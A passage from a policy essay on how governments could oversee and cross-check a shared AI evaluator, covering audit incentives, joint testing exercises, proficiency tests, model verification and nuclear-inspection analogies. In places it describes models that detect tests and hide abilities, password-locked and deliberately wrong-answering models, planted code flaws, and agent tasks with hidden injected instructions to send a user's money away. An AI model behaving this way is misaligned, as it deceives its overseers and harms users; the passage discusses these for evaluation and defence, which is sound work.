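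Some parts of this model apply to an AI evaluator better than others. In the model, monitoring only determines who gets a fixed profit, so Khalil and colleagues find that total welfare, including the entrepreneur's, is highest in the equilibrium with the least monitoring. But auditing an evaluator can prevent a wrong report about a dangerous AI model, which makes everyone better off. Governments also don't collect profits from the evaluator, and they have no obvious way to profit from misleading one another about its results.

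Governments that split the bill for audits can order too many. Suppose any of four governments can order an audit, and all four share the cost equally. One wants an audit of a specialised test that matters only to its own industry. The audit costs 8 and is worth 3 to that government and nothing to the others. The government pays 2, so it orders the audit and gains 1, while the group as a whole loses 5. The evaluator's staff also lose the time they spend answering the auditors' questions.

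*Coordination and the Provision of Incentives to a Common Regulated Firm* (Caro Burnett and Carrasco, 2011) models two regulators of a firm whose manager can work to cut costs or divert money to himself. The regulators can monitor him and set cost targets. In the paper's leading example, regulators who choose their monitoring separately do more of it than regulators who coordinate, which casts doubt on the idea that uncoordinated overseers do too little.

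Caro Burnett and Carrasco give two reasons why the regulators differ from the financiers. First, one regulator's monitoring makes the other's more productive, whereas the financiers' efforts partly duplicate each other. Second, the regulators can also use cost targets. The regulators tend to rely too much on monitoring and set targets that are too lenient, so the manager works less on cutting costs.

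The kind of audit may therefore matter as much as the number of overseers. If two governments would read the same test logs, each is likely to leave the job to the other. If one can inspect the computers while the other interviews the staff, each check may make the other more valuable, and the governments could end up checking too much. However, two theoretical papers are weak support for a general rule, and neither concerns a public evaluator.

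### Whether governments should share what they know

We have assumed so far that the governments all know the same things about the evaluator. In practice, the government that hosts its laboratory might see the staff at work every day, while a distant member sees only the annual report. The governments should usually share what they know.

Maier and Ottaviani (2008), in *Information Sharing in Common Agency*, looked for exceptions. In their model, two principals each receive a noisy measure of an agent's effort and base the agent's reward on it. The principals may differ in how accurate their measures are and how much they care about the agent's work. The agent dislikes risk, so basing its reward on a noisy measure is expensive.

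When principals keep their measures private, the strength of each one's reward does not depend on what the other offers. When they share their measures, each can rely on the other's rewards and offer weaker ones of its own. Sharing therefore gives them better information but more reason to free-ride. Maier and Ottaviani find that sharing always raises total welfare if the less informed principal cares either more about the work than the other does or much less. It lowers welfare only when that principal cares somewhat less.

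The exception can be small. In an example using their formulas, the two governments' measures have variances of 2 and 1, and the agent's risk aversion and cost of effort are both set to 1. Keeping the measures private is then better if the government with the less precise measure cares between about 31% and 75% as much as the other, but it raises total welfare by less than 1%.

They also find that effort and total welfare are the same whether one principal shares or both do. A single member that passes on its audit reports is therefore enough to produce both the benefit and the free-riding, which makes secrecy among overseers difficult to sustain and hardly worth the trouble. A shared evaluator's members would do better to exchange what they know and deal with free-riding by other means.

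### Evidence from committees in Congress

Real overseers may not behave like those in the models. The best evidence here comes from *Influencing the Bureaucracy*, in which Clinton, Lewis and Selin asked whether agencies that answer to more congressional committees give Congress more attention. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, a national commission recommended a single committee in each chamber to oversee homeland security. Congress instead left the new Department of Homeland Security answering to 108 committees and subcommittees.

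The three political scientists tried to survey every federal executive who administered or managed programmes in 2007 and 2008. Of 6,690 people, 2,225 from 128 agencies and bureaus gave at least a partial reply, a response rate of 33%. The executives estimated how many congressional committees actively oversaw their agency and rated how much influence the White House and the committees had over its policies. Subtracting the committees' rating from the White House's gave a score from −4, where Congress dominates, to +4, where the White House does.

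Congress had less influence over agencies that answered to more committees. Comparing 95 agencies, the researchers found that each step up in the number of committees, such as from "1–2" to "3–4", moved the score 0.22 points towards the White House, nearly a third of a standard deviation. Among individual executives, the shift was 0.07 or 0.08 points per step, about a tenth of a standard deviation. These figures account for other possible explanations, such as how many tasks an agency had, whether it mattered to the president's agenda, and differences in political views.

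Congress might also have assigned more committees to oversee agencies where the White House already had strong influence. But Clinton and his co-authors found no tendency for executives who reported growing White House involvement to also report more committees. Committee jurisdictions also change slowly, which makes such a response by Congress less likely.

The study measures what executives believed about influence, not whether anyone audited too little, and it covers only one Congress, in which Democrats faced a Republican president. Congress could have had less influence because its committees left the work to one another, as in Gailmard's model, or because they wanted different things. Clinton and colleagues tried to separate these explanations for 30 agencies. They found that the number of committees still had an effect and the ideological spread among them had no detectable one, but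 they describe this evidence as rather weak.

A shared evaluator has no president, but its director or a developer's home government could benefit in the same way, because either can act alone while a dozen members are still deciding who should object. The effect in Congress was moderate, though. Moving an agency from no committees to nine or more shifted an executive's score by only about half a standard deviation. Extra overseers therefore seem more likely to weaken the members' combined influence than to destroy it.

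Confusion about who is responsible may add to the problem. In the early 1990s, a joint committee of Congress needed three analyses, including a telephone survey of agencies, to find out which committees oversaw which agencies. It then decided against reorganising them. The members of a new evaluator could avoid such confusion by listing every overseer's tasks in the founding text.

### Routine audits and complaints

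Governments can look for problems on a schedule or wait for someone to report one. Political scientists call these methods police patrols and fire alarms, after a 1984 article by Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz. A government using patrols might examine every tenth report, while one relying on alarms would examine a report only after a developer, an employee or another member had complained.

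Complaints appeal to overseers because other people do most of the work of finding problems. Gailmard notes that McCubbins and Schwartz treated such information as nearly free, but he replies that outsiders may not know what overseers most need to find out, such as how much the agent's work has to cost. Acting on a complaint also takes time and money. If a complaint reaches twelve governments at once, each may again wait for the others, so the rules should name one office that must respond within a set time.

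Complaints about an AI evaluator would also leave out most missed dangers, because developers have no reason to dispute a report that finds no serious danger. Suppose the evaluator issues 40 reports a year, half of which find a serious danger, and two reports in each half are wrong. The developers complain about the two false alarms, but nobody complains about the two missed dangers.

If auditors can also examine ten of the 40 reports each year, chosen at random, they should expect to find an average of one missed danger every two years. If they choose all ten from the 20 reports in which the evaluator found nothing wrong, they should expect to find one of the two missed dangers each year. Both estimates assume that an audit always finds the error. The evaluator should therefore expect a review after every serious complaint, and frequent random audits of the reports in which it found nothing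 wrong.

Random selection also matters because staff who know when auditors will come can tidy up beforehand. But auditors would need access to the secret versions of reports, and some governments may have no one with both the clearance and the skill to read them.

### A pooled office, a rotating lead and public records

The members could assign the job to one audit office, take turns leading the oversight, or publish who has checked what. The table applies each option to the invented example of four governments that would each gain 10 from an audit.

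| Arrangement | If the audit costs 6 | If the audit costs 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Each government decides alone, without seeing the others' choices | About a 51% chance that nobody audits | Nobody audits |
| Pooled office with compulsory equal shares | The office audits, and each government pays 1.5 | The office audits, and each government pays 3 |
| Rotating lead overseer | The lead audits and pays 6 | The lead audits only if it expects the others to take their turns later |
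| Governments announce their decisions publicly, in a fixed order | The last government audits and pays 6 | Nobody audits, unless public credit is worth more than 2 |

A pooled audit office does best because it compares the cost of an audit with the benefit to all members. Gailmard uses such a united overseer as his benchmark. In the earlier example, where an audit succeeds 75% of the time, a pooled office would run both audits and raise the combined gain from 13 to 14.75. With such an office, better audit methods would never make the governments worse off. Caro Burnett and Carrasco also treat a common auditor as a form of full coordination, provided the regulators agree on targets and payments too.

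Khalil and his co-authors find that financiers can monitor too much when they share the cost of a single monitor but still make their own deals with the entrepreneur. This suggests that a pooled office could have the same problem. They recommend limiting such side deals, as the lead bank does when several banks lend to one borrower. Members of an evaluator could agree not to bargain privately with its staff over audits, and could set a yearly budget for the office.

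The governments would also need a rule for extra requests. A government that had to pay the full 8 for a specialised audit would not order one worth only 3 to it. But the same rule would block an audit worth 3 to each of the four governments, even though its total value of 12 exceeds its price. The office should therefore fund audits that serve everyone from a common budget and charge full price only for those that serve one member.

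The office would also have interests of its own. Its auditors might hope for jobs at the evaluator, or avoid awkward findings to stay on good terms with it. Khalil and his co-authors assume that a shared monitor causes no such problems. Governments could bar auditors from joining the evaluator for some years. They could also let the office's programme go ahead unless three quarters of the board voted to stop it, so that a few members couldn't block it to protect a director they liked.

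A rotating lead overseer would be cheaper to set up and would solve the volunteer's dilemma by assigning each year's audit to one government. If four governments took turns with an audit that costs 6, each would pay an average of 1.5 a year, as it would in a pool. An audit that costs 12 leaves the lead 2 worse off in its own year, so the lead needs to expect that doing the audit will keep the others auditing in their turns. A fixed end date would undermine that expectation, because the last government would have no reason to audit, the one before it would then have no later audits to protect, and so on back to the start.

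Rotation works badly when the members are very unequal. A country with no AI testers could do little in its year, and a large developer's home government might be in charge when the auditors should be examining reports on that developer's models. Each handover would also lose some expertise. Rotation could still be a sensible start for a group of four or five capable governments.

Published records of what each government audited, and when, would at least let governments know when nobody had done an audit. If they had to announce their decisions in a fixed order before a deadline, the last government would know if no audit would happen without it. However, Gailmard argues that deciding in sequence would not solve the problem he describes, because each government would still ignore the benefit to the others. Publicity makes a government more willing to do an expensive audit only if it gets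 some credit at home, and a government that audits for credit may choose whatever makes a good headline.

Publishing each member's effort could also lead the governments to check the evaluator too much. In the financiers' model, monitoring rises from too little to too much when each financier can verify the other's effort and make its own depend on it. Too much checking is probably the smaller risk for a shared evaluator, since a yearly budget can limit extra audits but can't make a reluctant government start one. The records should therefore list unaudited reports as well as audited ones.

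## How governments can check the evaluator's results

Auditors can confirm that the evaluator's staff did their work, but a careful team can still get the wrong answer. Suppose one member government doubts the score of 14 out of 20 in the invented cyber test, repeats the test and gets 9 out of 20. It then has to work out whether one team made a mistake, the teams tested different versions of the model, or the gap is due to chance.

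### Where errors come from

Testers can underestimate a model if they don't draw out its full ability. This work, called elicitation, includes wording the instructions well, supplying software tools and letting the model work for long enough, and it suffers when time is short. The American broadcaster NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' abilities in biology, had access to OpenAI's Astra for four business days before release. According to a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Governments can check for weak elicitation by giving a second team the same model and letting it choose its own methods. If the second team gets a higher score without cheating, the first score was too low.

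A model can fail a task for reasons unrelated to its ability, such as a missing file or a wrong answer key. To catch these faults, someone who knows the solution should complete every task in the test environment before any model tries it, and reviewers should read the transcripts of tasks that every model fails. A task can also be too easy because the model saw the answer in training. Testing the model on a new set of secret tasks would reveal this.

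A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would in use, or hide an ability. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by NPR, wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where models believe nobody is watching. Testers can present the same task once as a test and once as ordinary work, then compare the results. A difference is a warning sign, but finding none is less conclusive because the model may have recognised both versions as tests.

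The developer may also supply a different version from the one it later releases, by accident or on purpose, so governments need technical proof that the two are the same. When scoring requires judgement, such as whether an answer would really help a fraudster, markers can be biased for or against a company or country. Governments can check for this by having two people mark the same transcripts separately, with the model's name hidden.

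### Three scores for the same model

The International Network's joint testing exercises are the best direct evidence of how much results vary when several governments' testers work together. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) identifies three published exercises as of October 2026. All three aimed mainly to improve methods, so their scores are of little use for judging today's models.

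In the pilot, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. On GSM8K, a public set of school arithmetic problems, the model scored 96.4% in the US test and 89.9% in Singapore's, although both institutes had shown it the same eight worked examples. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the institutes shared their code and read the transcripts together to find out why. They had set different limits on how much the model could write, and their software extracted the final answer in different ways. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

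The UK's score was 94.8%, still 1.6 points below the American one. That gap is larger than the two institutes' stated margins of error combined (0.6 and 0.5 points). Such margins usually allow for chance but not for differences in method.

The institutes' results differed more on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions the text doesn't answer. The UK's score was 73.3, Singapore's 77.5 and the US's 82.7. The American testers had asked the model to reason step by step and spent longer refining detailed instructions, while the other two institutes gave it basic ones. All three scores are valid, because each measures what the model does with a certain amount of help. But if governments had agreed to act at a score of 80, only the American result would have led to action.

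The US also tested the model in 14 languages and found that it did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The testers gave it examples of reasoning only in English, so weak elicitation may explain part of the gap.

### Markers who disagree

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) summarises the exercise, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the main part in detail. Singapore's institute tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, using prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards. Members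 translated more than 6,000 prompts. A third AI model marked the answers, and people from the participating institutes checked its marks.

On average, human markers accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. The marking model's verdicts differed from theirs on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, but on no more than about 5% in four other languages. Often the answer gave the harmful information after an opening warning, and the marking model accepted it because of the warning.

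Japan's institute compared human marks with a marking model's marks on 400 Japanese answers from each of two models. The human markers rejected 81 of the first model's answers, and the marking model also rejected only 41 of those. For the second model, the human markers rejected 30 answers, and the marking model also rejected 11 of them. It never rejected an answer that the human markers had accepted. But the human markers could see which model had written each answer and what the marking model had decided, which may have swayed them. The true rate of disagreement could therefore be higher, and the Japanese team suggested hiding this information in future.

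People also disagreed with one another. When one model was asked how a rogue agent had disabled copyright enforcement, it gave similar answers in English and French. The English marker thought the answer was too vague to act on, but the French marker thought it was detailed enough. The Canadian team pointed out that a prompt involving T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was invalid under Canadian law because the poem's copyright there had expired in 2016. Governments have to agree beforehand on what counts as harm and under whose law, because more testing would not have resolved either problem.

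### Agents and broken tasks

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, and every member except the US took part. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on its two parts. The first part, led by Singapore, tested two unnamed models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked for help with a crime, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent requests that led the agent to a file with a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger.

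Of the two models tested, one behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average and the other in about 23%. Two other models marked the results. Depending on the language, one marking model disagreed with human markers on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. Agents are harder to mark because the marker has to follow a whole series of actions. When an agent began a criminal task and then stopped to ask a question, human markers counted it as a failure, but a marking model sometimes passed it.

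In at least seven English cases, the agent seemed to know it was in a simulation. In one, it invented an identity for a US Social Security application while advising that such simulations be used responsibly. This was unsafe under the test's rules, but testers can't tell from it whether the agent would have refused a real request.

The UK led the second part, on cybersecurity. With Australia and the EU AI Office, it tested two open-weight models on two public sets of hacking puzzles, Cybench and Intercode, with ten attempts at each puzzle. The choice of puzzles affected the score more than anything else the testers varied. In one set of runs, the stronger model solved about 68% of Intercode but about 11% of Cybench. A report that a model "solved 68% of hacking tasks" would therefore mean little without naming the test.

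Some failures were caused by faults in the tests, not by the models. One puzzle's instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and this caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another puzzle needed a file from the internet that the test environment could not reach, and both models failed it every time. The testers found these faults by reading transcripts and could not have found them from the scores alone.

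The testers also checked one plausible case of weak elicitation. The stronger model had used up its text allowance in about 81% of its failed attempts on Cybench, so it might have needed more. Doubling the allowance barely changed its score, because the model was mostly repeating itself.

### Who could repeat the tests

A government can check a result properly only if it can run the test itself. Adan and her co-authors, at the universities of Oxford and the Witwatersrand and the Centre for AI Security and Access, classified what each member did in the three exercises. Their framework, PAAI (power, access, adequacy and independence), separates authority over design, such as choosing the tasks and the scoring, from authority over the computers, money and model access that a test needs.

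| Member | Exercises led, wholly or in part | Exercises where it led or designed new parts | Exercises where it ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| European Union | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Kenya | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 |

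Kenya's institute wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and supplied the scoring method. Canada also has no recorded model runs, although it translated, marked and analysed results in both later exercises, so national wealth does not fully explain which countries ran the models. The marking models were generally least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's staff were well placed to notice the errors in Kiswahili but had little control over the tools that produced them.

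The coding relies on published documents, so "none recorded" does not mean a member did nothing, as Adan and colleagues stress. The pilot's report, for example, names only its three leaders. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists Japan as a leader of the third exercise, while the study gives it only a contributing role. The records also can't show whether Canada and Kenya chose their roles.

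Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. To check a shared evaluator, it would probably be enough if three or four members could rerun any test without the evaluator's help, provided they were not always the same members. Otherwise the rest would be trusting that small group instead of the evaluator.

### How chemists test their laboratories

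Two laboratories can agree because both have missed the same thing. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) addresses this with regular proficiency tests, in which laboratories analyse samples whose contents it already knows. Laboratories in its member states must pass these tests to be designated to analyse material from inspections.

For each test, one laboratory prepares samples of materials such as soil or water with traces of chemicals related to chemical weapons. The participants don't know which chemicals, if any, are in a sample. They have about two weeks to identify them and must support each answer with data from more than one analytical technique. Another laboratory helps mark the reports. Missing a chemical lowers the grade, while reporting a relevant chemical that isn't there means failing the test. To be designated, a laboratory needs at least two A grades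 and a B in its last three tests, as well as accreditation for its quality controls. If its results get worse, the OPCW can suspend it from real work.

Real samples go to at least two designated laboratories, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can include control samples whose contents only it knows. These control samples can cause trouble in a political dispute. After the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of a different agent, BZ. Because the OPCW had a record of what it had put in its own control sample, it could reply that the sample had contained a chemical used to make BZ.

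### Models with planted properties

An AI version would give evaluators models with known, hidden properties. Suppose one institute takes an open-weight model and makes eight versions of it. It gives four of them harmless extra training, so that evaluators can't spot the others just by looking for changes. It then plants one property in each of the remaining four:

- The first can solve problems in an invented programming language, but only when the prompt contains a password.
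- The second gives wrong answers on purpose whenever a question looks like part of a chemistry exam.
- The third adds a security flaw to any code it writes for one fictional bank.
- The fourth has memorised the answers to a well-known test, so its score overstates its ability.

A second institute confirms that the properties are there. The evaluator then receives all eight versions under code numbers and has three weeks to report what it finds, without being told how many are altered. A third institute grades the report. All the properties are harmless substitutes, so a leak would not give anyone a weapon.

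One round of four planted properties would not be enough, because an evaluator that finds each one 70% of the time has a 24% chance of finding all four. If the pass mark were 11 of 12 properties over three rounds, the same evaluator would pass only about 9% of the time, while one that finds each property 95% of the time would pass about 88% of the time.

Researchers have already tried parts of such a proficiency test. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and two colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then showed that a little further training could often bring it out. In 2025, a team led by researchers at Anthropic gave four groups a model with a hidden objective. Three groups found it, but the fourth, which had no access to the weights or the training data, did not. A proficiency test should therefore give the evaluator the same access it gets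 in real evaluations, or the grade will be a poor measure of its everyday work.

A chemist can prepare a sample that is known to be clean, but nobody knows everything an ordinary model can do. If the evaluator reports an unexpected ability in one of the four harmless versions, the marker therefore can't immediately fail the evaluator the way the OPCW would fail a laboratory. Another team should first try to reproduce the finding. Planted properties may also be easier to find than those that arise in normal training, so a good grade is better evidence of basic competence than of the ability to catch every danger.

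Evaluators, like models, may behave differently when they know they are being tested. An intake office could remove the developers' names from real models and occasionally add a planted model to the queue. It should keep a sealed record of each planted model so that it can explain later what it planted, as the OPCW did with a control sample in 2018.

### Proving which model was tested

The simplest proof that a released model is the one the evaluator tested is a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a whole file. If anyone changes even one of the model's weights, the code will almost certainly change. The evaluator can record the code during the test and compare it with the released model's code.

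Recording a hash of the model's weights works well for identifying the tested model when the evaluator holds the file. When the model runs on the developer's servers, the evaluator has to trust the developer about which file is in use. The hash also doesn't cover safeguards, instructions or tools, so two products built on the same underlying model, such as Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, could have identical weights and behave very differently. The record should therefore cover the whole system, and governments need a rule for which later changes require a new test.

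Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip that run only code both sides have approved. If the model runs there both during the test and after release, the evaluator can confirm that its code and weights are the same. The developer's weights and the evaluator's questions can both stay secret. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that the latest chips can already do some of this, a feature called confidential computing, but that a capable state might still break the protection.

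| Method | What it can establish | Whether it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing hashes | Two files are the same | Yes |
| Putting the same questions to the tested and released models | They behave alike on those questions | Yes, but it can miss rare differences |
| Confidential computing | Approved code ran on the stated weights | In part; probably not secure against every state |
| A neutral data centre that several governments build and guard | The same, with less reliance on the chip's own security | A proposal |
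| New chips with built-in verification | Potentially any fact about a computation | No; experts disagree on whether it is feasible |

The Board reports estimates for the last method that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Hashes and a visit to the data centre would probably settle most disputes between friendly governments. Rivals would need more, and Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. All of these methods can only prove which model was tested, and they don't improve a poor test.

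### Whether AI has anything to count

Critics of the nuclear comparison argue that the IAEA can verify agreements because it has something to measure. Its inspectors add the nuclear material a plant receives to its opening stock, subtract what leaves, and compare the result with what they find. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. There is no similar unit for a model's ability to carry out a cyberattack. Even on a reading test, the three institutes in the pilot each got a different score for the same model.

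Counting computing power, the usual proposal for verification, suits a treaty that limits how much of it a developer may use. The UN Scientific Advisory Board calls computing power detectable and quantifiable, and notes that one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. But counting chips doesn't help much with evaluation, because it can't show whether a model will help someone break into a bank. The Board accepts that many properties of frontier models are hard to verify directly, even for their developers.

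I think the objection is right about evaluation, but it overstates how exact nuclear accounting is. If a plant handled 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1%, the uncertainty would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA also relies on seals, cameras and inspectors' judgement. Still, it knows what it is trying to measure and roughly how large its error is. AI evaluators often know neither, so the OPCW's laboratories are a better model for them than the IAEA's accounts. Those laboratories mostly identify what is in a sample, and the OPCW can test how well they do it.

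### What repeated testing can settle

Repeating a test many times reduces the effect of chance on the result. A result of 14 successes in 20 runs is compatible with a true success rate between about 48% and 85%, while 140 successes in 200 runs narrows the range to about 63% to 76%. The government that got 9 out of 20 has not yet found an error, because two identical tests of the same model would differ by at least five successes about one time in seven.

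The July 2025 exercise shows why single attempts are unreliable. Over ten attempts at each Intercode puzzle, one model sometimes solved and sometimes failed 49% of the puzzles, and the other model 57%. The uncertainty in the overall success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so after that the testers would probably have learned more from new puzzles than from further attempts.

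Repeating the same test can't reveal an error that every run shares. If all the members use a puzzle with the wrong file name or the same lenient marking model, their results will agree and still be wrong. In a dispute, the second team should first rerun the original code on the same model to check for mistakes in how the test was run. It should then try its own tasks, prompts and markers. If the rerun matches the original result but the new test doesn't, the disagreement comes from the method, and the teams can look for the cause in the tasks, prompts and markers.

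A successful test is stronger evidence than a failed one. One genuine break-in, with a transcript that others can reproduce, proves that the model can break in under those conditions. A failure may only mean that the testers didn't find the right approach. Even if they did find it, a model that succeeds in 1% of attempts would have about an 82% chance of failing 20 times in a row, while an attacker who could try 300 times would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. An evaluator that reports no successes should state how many attempts it made and how hard it tried, and governments should not treat the result as proof that the model is safe.

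## How work is divided between shared and national evaluators

Repeating a test to check its result requires a second team with access to the model, and somebody has to employ that team. Governments could keep their national institutes and have them check one another's results, or put all their testers in one body, whose work nobody else could then repeat. Most international bodies in other fields use an arrangement between these two.

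Governments can divide the work of testing because it involves several jobs. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) splits an audit into developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. In a hypothetical cyber test, this means writing the tasks, running the model 20 times, and deciding whether 14 successes amount to a serious danger. One body can do all three jobs, or governments can share some and do the others nationally.

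### Four arrangements

The table compares four ways to divide the work. An evaluator is captured if it serves the company or government it is supposed to check.

| Arrangement | Who tests | Who judges the evidence | Who pays | If one evaluator is wrong or captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One central evaluator | Its own staff | Its own staff, under rules the members set | All members | Every member gets the same wrong answer, and no other team can correct it |
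| A lead national institute that serves others | That institute | That institute, though other governments may read its report differently | Its own taxpayers, perhaps with fees from the others | Every government that relies on it is misled, and only its own government can replace its director |
| Mutual recognition among institutes | Whichever institute gets the model | The same institute, and the others accept its verdict | Each government pays for its own institute | A wrong verdict counts in every member country until somebody challenges it |
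| A central body alongside national ones | Both, together or separately | Each reaches its own conclusion | Members pay for both | The other body may notice, unless it has made the same mistake |

A central evaluator is the cheapest to run. If a full test costs 2 million euros, four governments pay 8 million in total to test separately, but only 2 million, or half a million each, to share a central evaluator.

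A lead institute is the quickest arrangement to set up because the institute already exists. But it works on its own government's priorities, and the other governments lose access to a model whenever the lead does, as they would have during the 2026 dispute over British access.

Mutual recognition needs no new body, but it is only as strict as the most lenient institute. Suppose each of four institutes misses a given danger 20% of the time, independently of the others. If a developer can withdraw from an institute that finds the danger and apply to the next, there is a 59% chance that at least one will clear the model. The institutes could prevent this by keeping a common register of applications and refusing any model that another institute has not finished testing.

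Running a central body alongside national ones costs more, and the benefit to members depends on how different the evaluators are. Two evaluators that each miss a danger 20% of the time, independently, will both miss it only 4% of the time. But if half of each evaluator's misses come from a fault they share, such as a set of tasks that can't reveal the danger, both will miss it about 11% of the time, and four such evaluators would still all miss it 10% of the time. A second team with its own methods therefore adds much more than a third or fourth team using the same methods as the first. More evaluators also raise more false alarms. If each independently reports a danger in 5% of harmless models, at least one of four will do so in about 19% of them.

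### Two inspectorates in the same nuclear plants

Since 1991, Argentina and Brazil have run a shared body, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), alongside their national ones. ABACC and the IAEA both verify that the two countries use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes.

A Commission of four people, two from Argentina and two from Brazil, sets ABACC's policy and supervises its secretariat. The secretariat has six Argentine and six Brazilian officers, and the top two swap posts every year. ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists 100 inspectors, 53 from Brazil and 47 from Argentina. They have jobs in their own country's nuclear industry, and the secretariat calls them in for particular missions to inspect plants in the other country.

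In 2024, 55 of these inspectors carried out 112 inspections and 61 visits to check the design of plants. The work took 543 inspector-days, or about ten days per inspector. Governments can therefore keep a large pool of qualified inspectors without a large permanent staff. They contribute to the pool partly in kind. According to ENULA's *32 aniversario de la agencia brasileno argentina de contabilidad y control* (2023), Argentina's nuclear regulator has supplied both money and trained experts.

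An inspector from the neighbouring country knows what a nuclear plant should look like and has a reason to inspect it carefully. But each country could also inspect the other leniently and expect the same in return.

*30 years of ABACC* (Marzo, Maceiras and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure when figures don't match. The inspectors record their own conclusions, headquarters evaluates them again, and the secretariat informs the country's nuclear authority. A discrepancy that nobody can resolve may become an "anomaly", which the secretariat must report to the Commission. The Commission then informs the country concerned. If that country has broken its commitments, the Commission informs both governments, and the country must put the matter right.

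ABACC would be weak on its own. Its Commission has four members, two from each country, so a majority against either country needs the vote of one of that country's own members. ABACC's agreement with the IAEA, which took effect in March 1994, partly makes up for this. The IAEA must verify ABACC's findings, including by taking its own measurements, and it can disagree without the Commission's permission.

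Under the same agreement, the two agencies must avoid unnecessary duplication. They share evidence, but each has to reach its own conclusion. Their inspectors visit plants together when they can, and about 40 sets of common procedures cover the use of each other's equipment. The agencies also plan purchases jointly and use the same software to audit a plant's records. Of the 80 surveillance cameras in the two countries, 47 belong to ABACC. The committee that oversees the agreement met for the 24th time in November 2026, according to ABACC (2026).

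Sharing equipment also means that a faulty camera can mislead both agencies. The number of layers is a burden too. A speaker in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Afternoon Session* counted four (the plant operator, the national authority, ABACC and the IAEA) and said the system is complicated, with many interfaces, but works.

That is probably right, though most of the evidence comes from people who work for ABACC, as all five of the 2021 paper's authors did. The agency found no sign of a violation in 2024, so that year doesn't show how the Commission would treat a serious case. ABACC also followed years of confidence-building, with the two countries' presidents issuing joint declarations on nuclear policy from 1985, so the inspections confirmed trust that already partly existed.

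Cross-inspection would suit two countries with comparable AI developers. French testers could examine models from Canada's Cohere, for example, while Canadian testers examined those from France's Mistral AI. Cross-inspection would work less well for an evaluator with many member countries, because most of them have no developer to offer for inspection in return, and the US would give far more access than it received. Governments also couldn't follow ABACC in borrowing inspectors from industry, because an AI company would be unlikely to let a competitor's engineer study its unreleased model. The testers would have to come from national institutes.

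Euratom, the European atomic energy community, instead uses full-time inspectors, who are officials of the European Commission and check civil nuclear material throughout the EU. The Commission can penalise a plant operator directly and, in the most serious cases, take away its nuclear material, whereas ABACC can only inform governments. The IAEA also verifies Euratom's work, and in 1992 the two agreed on the principle "one job, one person". If both need the same seal checked, one inspector checks it and both use the result. This saves more effort than a joint visit, but the IAEA then has to trust Euratom's inspectors to do the job properly.

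### Shared data and national judgement

The Vienna-based organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban goes further in separating evidence from judgement. It runs a worldwide network of stations that pick up the tremors, sound waves and radioactive traces of an explosion. Its data centre sends member states the raw recordings and its own list of events, and it can screen out events that look natural. But the organisation does not announce that a country has tested a bomb, because the treaty leaves that judgement to the states.

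This spares the organisation from accusing its own members and lets governments correct one another. In August 1997, American officials suspected that a tremor near Russia's Arctic test site on Novaya Zemlya was a secret nuclear test. Seismologists with recordings from several countries placed it under the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometres from the site. By November, US intelligence had accepted that it was not a nuclear explosion. If the US alone had held the data, the suspicion might have lasted much longer.

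A shared AI evaluator could send its members the transcripts and scores from a test and leave each government to judge whether the model is dangerous. One government might treat 14 successes in 20 runs as an emergency, and another might not. The evaluator's director would have no verdict to soften under pressure, and a government captured by special interests could not impose its misjudgment on the other members.

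The comparison has limits. The stations can detect a large explosion without the permission of the state that set it off, but an evaluator can't test a closed model without being given access. A seismic recording is also harmless, while a transcript of a successful cyberattack may show others how to carry out another. Both kinds of record need experts to interpret them. A small country that received 20 transcripts, each covering many hours of work, would probably ask a larger ally what they meant, and would then depend on a lead national institute after all.

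### National experts and one opinion

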